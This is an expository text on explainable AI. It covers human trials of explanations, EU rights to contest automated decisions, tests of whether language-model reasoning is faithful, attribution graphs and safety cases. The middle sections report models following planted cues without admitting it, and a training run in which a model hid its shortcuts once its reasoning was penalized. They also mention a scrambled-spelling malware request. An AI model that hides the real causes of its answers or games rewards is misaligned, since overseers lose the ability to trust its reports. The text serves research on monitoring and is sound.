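The best evidence that explanations help comes from experts doing tasks close to their jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two such experiments. In one, workers at a Siemens electronics factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of products. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score for each picture, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on pictures with a defect or lesion and accuracy on pictures without one.

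| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, though the fall from 57.7% to 50.8% may be chance. Their decisions still improved overall, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let a be the share of AI predictions that are correct, r the share of correct predictions that people follow, and w the share of wrong ones that they overrule. For a yes-or-no decision,

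accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w.

With the radiologists' figures, the heatmaps change accuracy by 0.097·a − 0.069·(1 − a), which is positive whenever the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. So an explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often can improve their decisions if the AI is accurate enough. But accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If the AI is right 80% of the time, these heatmaps do more harm than good when following a wrong prediction is more than 5.6 times as harmful as overruling a correct one, which could easily be the case in a hospital. A trial should therefore report r and w separately.

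Later medical studies suggest a smaller benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases to diagnose in their own words. One group worked alone. The language model GPT-4 gave the others a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

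However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, so some of the benefit came from better answers. Among the cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were equally good in every format, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the steps and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Help also mattered least in these cases. Radiologists still did better with the steps in a separate calculation that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes. The evidence suggests that reading the reasoning helps, but by less than 7.2 points.

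The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 25% to 31% for the other two formats. The alternatives on the list evidently did not work as arguments against the first diagnosis.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with an importance map as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating gestational age moved much closer to the AI's estimate once they saw it. Adding an explanation did not significantly change how much they relied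 on the AI, but it made them slightly more confident.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning increased their trust without a matching gain in judgment. They asked 752 participants to decide which job applicants to hire. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had each applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, which they knew the AI lacked. Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their mind.

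The extra rating improved everyone's decisions, but less when they could read the AI's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with a short version and 15.0 with a long one. In those later rounds, people who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI about 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 77% for those who didn't. Their gain may be smaller partly because they started out more accurate, since the reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first rounds, when the AI had all the information. Still, the experiment matches a common situation in hospitals and banks, where people are put in charge partly because they know things the model doesn't.

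An explanation can also look helpful because the test counts only cases in which the AI was right. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studies people without medical training who read radiology reports. When they would have misread a report and the AI was right, 88.9% of their final answers were correct with an explanation and 76.4% without. A merely persuasive explanation would produce the same improvement, so testers have to compare this result with the result for cases in which the AI was wrong.

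Some explanations have no effect because people don't read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) was planned as a comparison of text and picture explanations, but found that many participants spent very little time on either, especially when the AI agreed with them. Recording reading time takes almost no effort and lets testers tell an unhelpful explanation from an unread one.

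### What EU law gives the person affected

Radiologists can overrule the AI, but a refused loan applicant can only ask for reasons and object. When a computer makes a significant decision without human involvement, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the person a right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the EU's Court of Justice gave "decision" a broad meaning in credit scoring in 2023.

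A phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that her right to information entitled her to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

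In work on explanation methods, "actually applied" is a faithfulness requirement and "intelligible" is a legibility requirement. A convincing explanation that does not match the network's calculation should therefore fail, no matter how many people approve of it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can do so if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, even when a person made the decision based on the system's output. The right covers most systems on one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, which includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

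Article 86 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for systems on this list. The Article 86 right depends on that definition and may be hard to use in the meantime, so a lender should check the amended text before settling on a date.

The new Consumer Credit Directive is more specific. EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write it into national law, and those laws apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The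 directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000.

None of these texts specifies an explanation method, a radius or a pass mark, so a lender has to choose all three and be ready to defend each choice.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A right to contest a decision is of little use if the explanation gives the applicant no grounds for doing so. Much earlier work dealt with recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different decision next time. Contesting a refusal is different because the applicant thinks it was wrong to begin with.

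Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards. If the lender wants to accept everyone whose chance of repaying, given their data, is above 50%, a decision is wrong when the model's estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of 50%. The paper examines three ways an explanation can clash with common sense and proves that each establishes only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Its counterexamples use a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true chance of repaying is x, so the lender should accept applicants above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x after that, so it accepts applicants between 0.25 and 0.75.

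In the first clash, the model refuses an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual shows that it would have accepted her at 0.26. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the decisions must be wrong. The wrong one is the acceptance at 0.26, because that person has only a 26% chance of repaying, so her refusal was correct.

The second involves LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs near the applicant. At x = 0.6, LIME's formula correctly shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although a higher x should only help. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict reveals a wrong estimate nearby if LIME varies the features independently and the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance that the feature contributes to the formula. The model's estimate at x = 0.6 is in fact wrong, since it is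 0.8 and should be 0.6. But both numbers are above one half, so the decision is right, as is every other decision for x within 0.1 of this applicant's.

In the third, an anchor (a set of conditions under which the decision very probably stays the same) conflicts with a reason that people consider sufficient for the opposite decision. If cases that meet the conditions of both the anchor and the reason are more common than exceptions to the anchor, the model decides some nearby case wrongly. For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor could be "x is between 0.25 and 0.75, so accept", and the reason "x is below 0.5, so refuse". The two conflict at 0.49, where the model is wrong to accept, but it was right to accept the applicant at 0.55.

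All three results depend on the assumption that common sense is correct, which it often isn't. They also don't cover discrimination, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

According to the same paper, three kinds of evidence are strong enough to justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof of a mistake in the applicant's data. If the applicant can prove the true values, and the model would have accepted her with them, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. She has to see the data the lender used in order to find such a mistake, and she has to be able to run the model on the corrected values in order to show that the mistake mattered.

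The second kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender's training procedure could have produced any of 100 such models, of which 30 would accept an applicant and 70 would refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the 30% is the chance that a randomly chosen model would accept her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If she should have been refused, the 30 models that would accept her are wrong and the lender's model is right. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her application again, but it does not show what that person should decide.

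The third kind is relevant information that the model never considered, such as the earlier drafts of a student accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that the best possible decisions are wrong no more often, on average, when they are based on more information. Their proof works for a decision threshold of 50% but fails for some others. For example, a lender might accept only applicants with more than a 90% chance of repaying. If a group of applicants has a 94% chance, the lender accepts them all and is wrong about 6% of them. If new information then shows that half of them are certain to repay and the other half have an 88% chance, the lender refuses the second half and is wrong about 44% of the group.

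The theorem holds again if mistakes are weighted by their cost. A 90% threshold makes sense for a lender that considers one bad loan as costly as nine wrong refusals, and with those weights the new information does reduce the total cost. But for an applicant in the second half, it has turned an acceptance into a refusal. The general argument for considering all the evidence is sound, but it does not guarantee that a given individual benefits.

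### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask only whether a counterfactual gives someone enough evidence to demand a review, not whether it proves that the decision was wrong. A counterfactual about a forbidden feature can meet this lower standard. For example, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is a strong reason to reopen a case, even if other changes would also have led to an interview.

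Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. Programs usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision, and for recourse they favour features that people can change, unlike race, sex and age. A company can also choose among many true counterfactuals to find one that gives the applicant nothing to object to.

Errors in the data or the calculation are even easier to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income, but its record is out of date or its formula for the ratio is wrong. She would notice the error if the counterfactual gave a required ratio that she knew she already met. But a counterfactual in which she is approved for a smaller loan would be true and would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

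For other errors, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The number is limited because enough answers can reveal private data or let someone copy the model. For example, a rejected job applicant with bipolar disorder could ask whether a better score on a personality test would have got him an interview. Since he might not think to ask this, they also recommend access to case workers who know the model and the law, and a summary of the features that most affect the model's decisions on average. They accept that all this costs money, and leave open how much a right to explanation is worth.

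Their proposal and the one by Freiesleben and colleagues both let people query the model. But Aisha should see the recorded values before she asks any questions. Otherwise, she could use up her questions on a model that works perfectly, when the fault is in the number the bank feeds into it.

A small allowance of questions also cannot rule out discrimination, because a model may treat white men better without favouring all men or all white people. Five yes-or-no features that an employer must not use give 31 combinations to change, so an applicant with ten questions cannot test most of them. The employer can test all 31 in seconds, and a regulator could require it to do so for every rejected applicant. Those tests would still miss discrimination by a model that is not given a person's race but infers it from their postcode.

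## Explaining a single answer from a large language model

An employer can test all 31 combinations of five forbidden features because its model takes them as separate inputs. A large language model may receive the same application as several pages of text. Its features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a long prompt has thousands of them.

A large language model runs once for every token it writes, and each run takes in the prompt and everything written so far. An answer of 500 tokens is a sequence of 500 decisions, and someone has to choose which to explain. If a refusal begins "Thank you for your application", explaining the first token doesn't explain why the model refused. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing models on questions with one-word or one-letter answers.

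Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. These networks are far too large for verifiers, so only experiments can show whether such an explanation is true.

### Planting a cue

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model reads it back as it writes the rest. But something else in the prompt may also have affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The standard test for such omissions works like this:

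1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of these contain reasoning that acknowledges the cue's influence.

The test works because the tester planted one cause of the answer and so knows that a faithful explanation should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found that models followed planted biases without mentioning them. In a later test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

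Young applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of six kinds of cue. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a cue. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of cue. It was 53.9% for cues that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion and 35.5% for cues that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

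These rates depend on what the grader counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the opinion cues, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The 2026 rates are so not directly comparable with the earlier 25% and 39%, and a specification that sets a minimum rate also has to state the grading method.

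Some switches may have nothing to do with what the cue suggests, because any added text can change an uncertain model's answer. With four options, a model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason still has a one-in-three chance of picking the suggested one. The test would then count its explanation as unfaithful for omitting the cue, even though the suggestion didn't influence the answer. Testers can estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the cue.

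It also matters which text the user gets to read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the cue in 10,506 answers that a cue had changed:

| Where the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The final answer alone contained no reference to the cue in about two-thirds of the cases. But keyword matching is a generous measure, since it would also count reasoning that quotes the cue and claims to ignore it.

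### Testing the reasoning behind one answer

An acknowledgment rate describes a model's behavior across many prompts, so it can't explain why the model refused a particular applicant. To study a single refusal, a tester can adapt the method by removing a suspected cause from the real prompt instead of planting one. Suppose a model refuses an applicant, and its reasoning mentions only her income. The tester deletes her postcode and compares the model's answers with and without it. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each version needs several runs. If the model refuses her in 19 of 20 runs with the postcode and 8 of 20 without it, the postcode affected the decision even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

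If the refusals continue, the postcode may still have played a part, like asthma in the young patient whose age alone was enough for a low-risk rating. The test also can't find causes that nobody thinks to remove.

Even reasoning that mentions every cause may not be how the model reached its answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using that step. If it doesn't, the step may have been unnecessary, or the model may have noticed and corrected the mistake.

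Some of a model's computation never appears in writing. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth" to do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. A model's written reasoning can explain less of an answer when more of the work is done this way.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

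If a model's reasoning often leaves out the real cause of its answer, developers may want to train it to write better explanations, but this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

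Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is the drop in how often terms related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

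Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The exact numbers may not carry over to other systems, because they come from one small run that was not part of any production model. But a model can avoid a penalty on admitted shortcuts either by not taking them or by not admitting them, and training rewards both equally.

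The same problem could arise if developers trained a model on people's ratings of its explanations. If a doctor gave a bad rating to "low risk, because the patient has asthma", the model might learn to leave out asthma while still relying on it. Google cites its result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

But leaving the reasoning alone does not make it faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues trained models on outcomes alone, and that the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A more promising approach is to reward true explanations in cases where the tester knows the cause. Young cites work in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between what models wrote and what influenced them. Developers who train on planted cues should test on different kinds of cue, since the model may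 have learned to mention only the kinds it saw in training.

### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can also trace the model's internal computation instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which trace this computation for one output token on one prompt.

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) are blocks of ordinary units that process each position separately. The researchers considered single units too hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so they trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to replace the MLPs. It is made of what this section calls internal features, which are parts of the computation, unlike the input features discussed so far. For example, one internal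 feature might become active when the text is about sport.

Each internal feature reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for active internal features,

where y is the output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and the sum runs over all layers. The penalty keeps most internal features inactive at any moment, so a graph needs to include only a small fraction of them. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, with 235 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

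Errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces every MLP. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts, after the researchers had removed the easiest ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a much narrower set of prompts, so the difference doesn't show that replacement models have improved that much.

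To study one prompt, researchers add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where information moves, and the factors that rescale the model's state between layers. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this match is guaranteed because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the match holds only for that one input.

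The three-input network shows why an exact match proves little. Suppose a replacement for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes 0.5·x1 + 0.4·x2. At (1, 1, 1) it gives 0.9 instead of 1, so an error term of 0.1 brings the total score to 1.2, as in the original. But if x2 falls to 0 and the error term stays fixed, the replacement scores 0.8 and still accepts, while the original scores 0.2 and rejects.

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active internal features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

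A = a · w,

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. Because the researchers froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors, the edges into an internal feature add up to its total input. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to the answer "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the score of every sport. The other starts from the name and raises basketball while lowering football.

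The full graph can have millions of edges, so a program keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output, counting both direct and indirect paths. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A graph's completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. People then group similar nodes by hand and draw a simpler diagram, which is the version most readers see. The researchers did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for.

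### What the graph cannot explain

Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph does not show what produced them. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Claude refused, but the graph could not show which part of the request had led to the refusal.

The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they do not explain why the model attends where it does. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the letter B to an internal feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not explain how Claude had recognized that option as correct. *Circuit Tracing* describes the graphs as essentially useless in many cases like this, where the important step is choosing where to attend.

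The graph also normally omits inactive internal features, though their inactivity can affect the answer. For example, Claude has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it invented a fact may therefore require finding out what kept those features inactive. The researchers investigated this by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

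### Changing an internal feature and watching the output

Researchers can test a graph's predictions on the original model. They change an internal feature's activity, insert the result into the model's computation, and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. In the basketball example, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

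The sum 36 + 59 gave a more mixed result. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The separation between the last digit and the rough size of the total held up well, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

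In more systematic tests on many pairs of internal features, the influence of one feature on a later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The researchers also compared the effects of making the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Claims about neighbouring steps are therefore better supported than claims about long chains of steps.

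The successful case studies are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers usually changed several internal features at once, chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, and mainly checked whether the output moved in the right direction. They also kept the attention patterns fixed. In many experiments, they set features to the negative of their normal activity, which never occurs when the transcoder runs normally.

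*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition of faithfulness that would exclude some of these choices. It requires first stating a set of changes and a tolerance. The explanation is faithful if it predicts the effect of each change within that tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the altered states. This definition would be useful in a specification because an experiment could refute the claim that the graph is faithful.

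*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs cannot show that a replacement is faithful to the original, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. But the paper notes that in Anthropic's experiments the researchers measured how a change affected the original model's output, which is better evidence. In the three-input example, setting x2 to 0 in the original network would show that the replacement is unfaithful.

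*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers often consider a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but components outside it may handle unusual cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes related circuits whose interpreted parts had a faithfulness score of only 0.21. Removing some of these circuits' error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted parts depended on unexplained ones.

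*DifFRACT* (2026) tested the method on an image generator. With all 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, the generator produced recognizably similar pictures from the same prompts. This is encouraging because the similarity was not guaranteed without error terms, but the test again compares only outputs.

### Which requirements these explanations can meet

Testers can check both kinds of explanation against the requirements for a valid explanation, though the experiments differ:

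| Requirement | Written reasoning | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | ask readers what the text claims about the model | ask readers what the simplified diagram claims |
| Sufficiency | change parts of the prompt that the reasoning does not mention, and see if the answer stays | replace everything outside the graph with average values, and see if the output stays |
| Minimality | delete one step at a time | remove one node at a time |
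| Faithfulness to a stated question | plant a cue or remove a suspected cause | change internal features in the original model |
| Stability | reword the prompt and compare the reasons | reword the prompt and compare the graphs |
| Usefulness to a person | a trial with the intended users | a trial with the intended users |

None of these experiments proves that an explanation is correct, and the scores can depend on details of the test. *Circuit Tracing* cites work by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly minor changes in how researchers removed the rest of the model greatly changed a circuit's score.

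Researchers have begun to use graphs to check written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds compact graphs for selected sentences of the reasoning and looks for mismatches between the text and the model's internal steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for patterns in the graphs that distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, which tests whether the reasoning is correct rather than whether it is faithful. Both methods are limited by gaps in the graphs, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate an answer further, but finding none is only weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

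Building a graph also requires access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides software for popular open-weight models. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a new transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take roughly 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet cannot build a graph, but it can still remove the postcode from an application and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

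## Building the evidence into a safety case

Whoever approves a network may receive proofs, stability tests and trials with people, each covering a different part of the question. A safety case sets out how this evidence combines. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a safety case as a justification that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment.

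### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this network is safe enough to help read chest X-rays in this hospital". An argument splits the claim into smaller claims, and splits those again until each rests on evidence, such as a proof or a test result. The case also states its assumptions, for instance that the hospital keeps its current scanners. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) provides templates in this form.

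In Zhao and colleagues' framework, a network is safe enough if it has every safety property the application needs. Reliability and interpretability are two of these properties. The paper works out the argument for reliability in detail but leaves the other properties as an undeveloped goal, with only a short sketch for interpretability. Co-author Xiaowei Huang also led the 2018 survey that listed instance-wise interpretability as a safety property.

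*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) develops the missing branch. It splits the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context" into three parts. First, the interpretability method must answer the question people have and be faithful enough to the model. Second, explanations must reach the right people at the right time and place. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while explanations of a self-driving car's decisions may be needed only after an incident. Third, the audience must be able to understand the format.

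Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. They count this as faithful by definition because the clinician sees the system's actual structure. This is true only of the structure, and they acknowledge that neither network is itself interpreted. The second network may rely on a pattern in the map that no clinician would notice, so the map alone does not explain why a particular patient got a particular diagnosis.

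A safety case also has to include an account of how the explanation prevents harm. If the argument is that doctors will catch more of the network's mistakes because they see a heatmap, the evidence has to be a trial that measures how often doctors overrule wrong outputs. In the chest X-ray trial by Senoner and colleagues, the heatmaps did not increase how often doctors did this, so they could not support the argument, however faithful they were.

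### The share of decisions with a good explanation

Huang and colleagues' original definition judges one explanation at a time. Zhao and colleagues extend it to a system in use:

I_N = Σ A(x)·O(x).

The sum runs over all possible inputs. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x occurs in use, and A(x) is 1 if the explanation agrees with a human's and 0 otherwise. Suppose 80% of a bank's loan applications are routine and 20% are unusual, and the explanations agree with a human's for 95% of the routine applications and 60% of the unusual ones. Then I_N = 0.8·0.95 + 0.2·0.6 = 0.88.

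This is the figure an operator wants, but the paper determines A(x) by comparing the explanation with a human's explanation of the true answer. When the network is wrong, a faithful explanation of its mistake will usually disagree with the human's and so lower I_N, as the asthma explanation would. For a safety case, it is better to set A(x) to 1 when the explanation is true of the network and its readers can understand it. The rest of this section calls such an explanation adequate.

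I_N also weights explanations by how often they occur, not by how much harm they could do. A bank whose refusals are rare could explain every one of them wrongly and still have a high I_N, so it should report refusals separately.

### From verified regions to a bound

Zhao and colleagues propose three steps for estimating I_N:

1. Verify regions around known inputs in which the explanation is robust, and take the share of the input space that they cover as a bound on I_N.
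2. Estimate how far to trust the assumptions behind that bound.
3. Update the result with data from use.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with reliability, for inputs along a line. A verifier proves that the network's label stays the same within some distance of each known input. If the proven stretches cover all but a share u of the line, and all inputs are equally likely, the error rate is at most u. This assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that neighbouring inputs have the same true label. An assessor who is 70% sure of these assumptions assigns a probability of θ = 0.7 to the error rate being at most u. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has a rigorous way to arrive at θ, and that it may have to come from expert judgement.

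Regions that can easily cover a line cover almost none of an input space with many features. A radius of 5% around a 784-pixel digit covers at most a tenth of each pixel's range, and so at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the input space. Sixty thousand such regions would still cover practically none of it. Zhao and colleagues say that other operational profiles can replace the uniform one, but this hardly helps with images, because a new handwritten digit will almost never lie within 5% of an old one in every pixel. The first step is realistic mainly for tables with a few columns.

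### Stable and wrong

A worse problem with applying the first step to explanations instead of labels is that no data set contains the correct explanations, whereas for reliability it already has the correct label at the centre of each region. Proving that an explanation stays the same does not show that it is correct.

The three-input network accepts when ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2·x3 exceeds 0.5. A method that explains every decision with "because of x3" has a verified share of 100%, but if none of these explanations is adequate, I_N is 0.

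The explanation must also be adequate throughout the region, not just at its centre, for the verified share to bound I_N. Suppose the method gives the same explanation for every acceptance, "x1 and x2 guarantee this, whatever x3 is". That is true at (1, 1, 1), but it holds only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. If all inputs are equally likely, that covers 69% of acceptances. In the other 31%, acceptance also depended on x3.

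An assessor can close part of this gap by asking for a proof about what the explanation claims instead of how it is worded. For a sufficient feature set, this takes only one verifier query, in which the features in the set may move within a small radius and the others may take any value. In the example, the network still accepts for every x3 as long as x1 and x2 both stay above 0.75. This proof shows that the explanation is true for about a third of all acceptances.

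The remaining gap is that a true explanation may still confuse readers. Judges have to assess the explanation at the centre of the region and at a sample of inputs from its edges, where the explanation is most likely to stop making sense. For importance scores, the assessor first has to write down what the scores are supposed to imply. No verifier can handle a language model, so the verification step contributes nothing there and the case has to rest on experiments and samples from use.

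### Adding data from use

Suppose an operator draws 299 decisions independently from those the system makes in use, and judges find every explanation adequate. If 1% or more of explanations were inadequate, the chance of such a clean run would be at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

The operator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1% and I_N is above 0.99. With 298 decisions, a system with a 1% failure rate would have just over a 5% chance of passing. A limit of 1 in 10,000, which Zhao and colleagues use in a reliability example, would require 29,956 decisions without a failure. For the 1% limit, a plan that tolerates one inadequate explanation needs 473 decisions. The operator has to choose the plan beforehand, because extending the sample after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass by luck.

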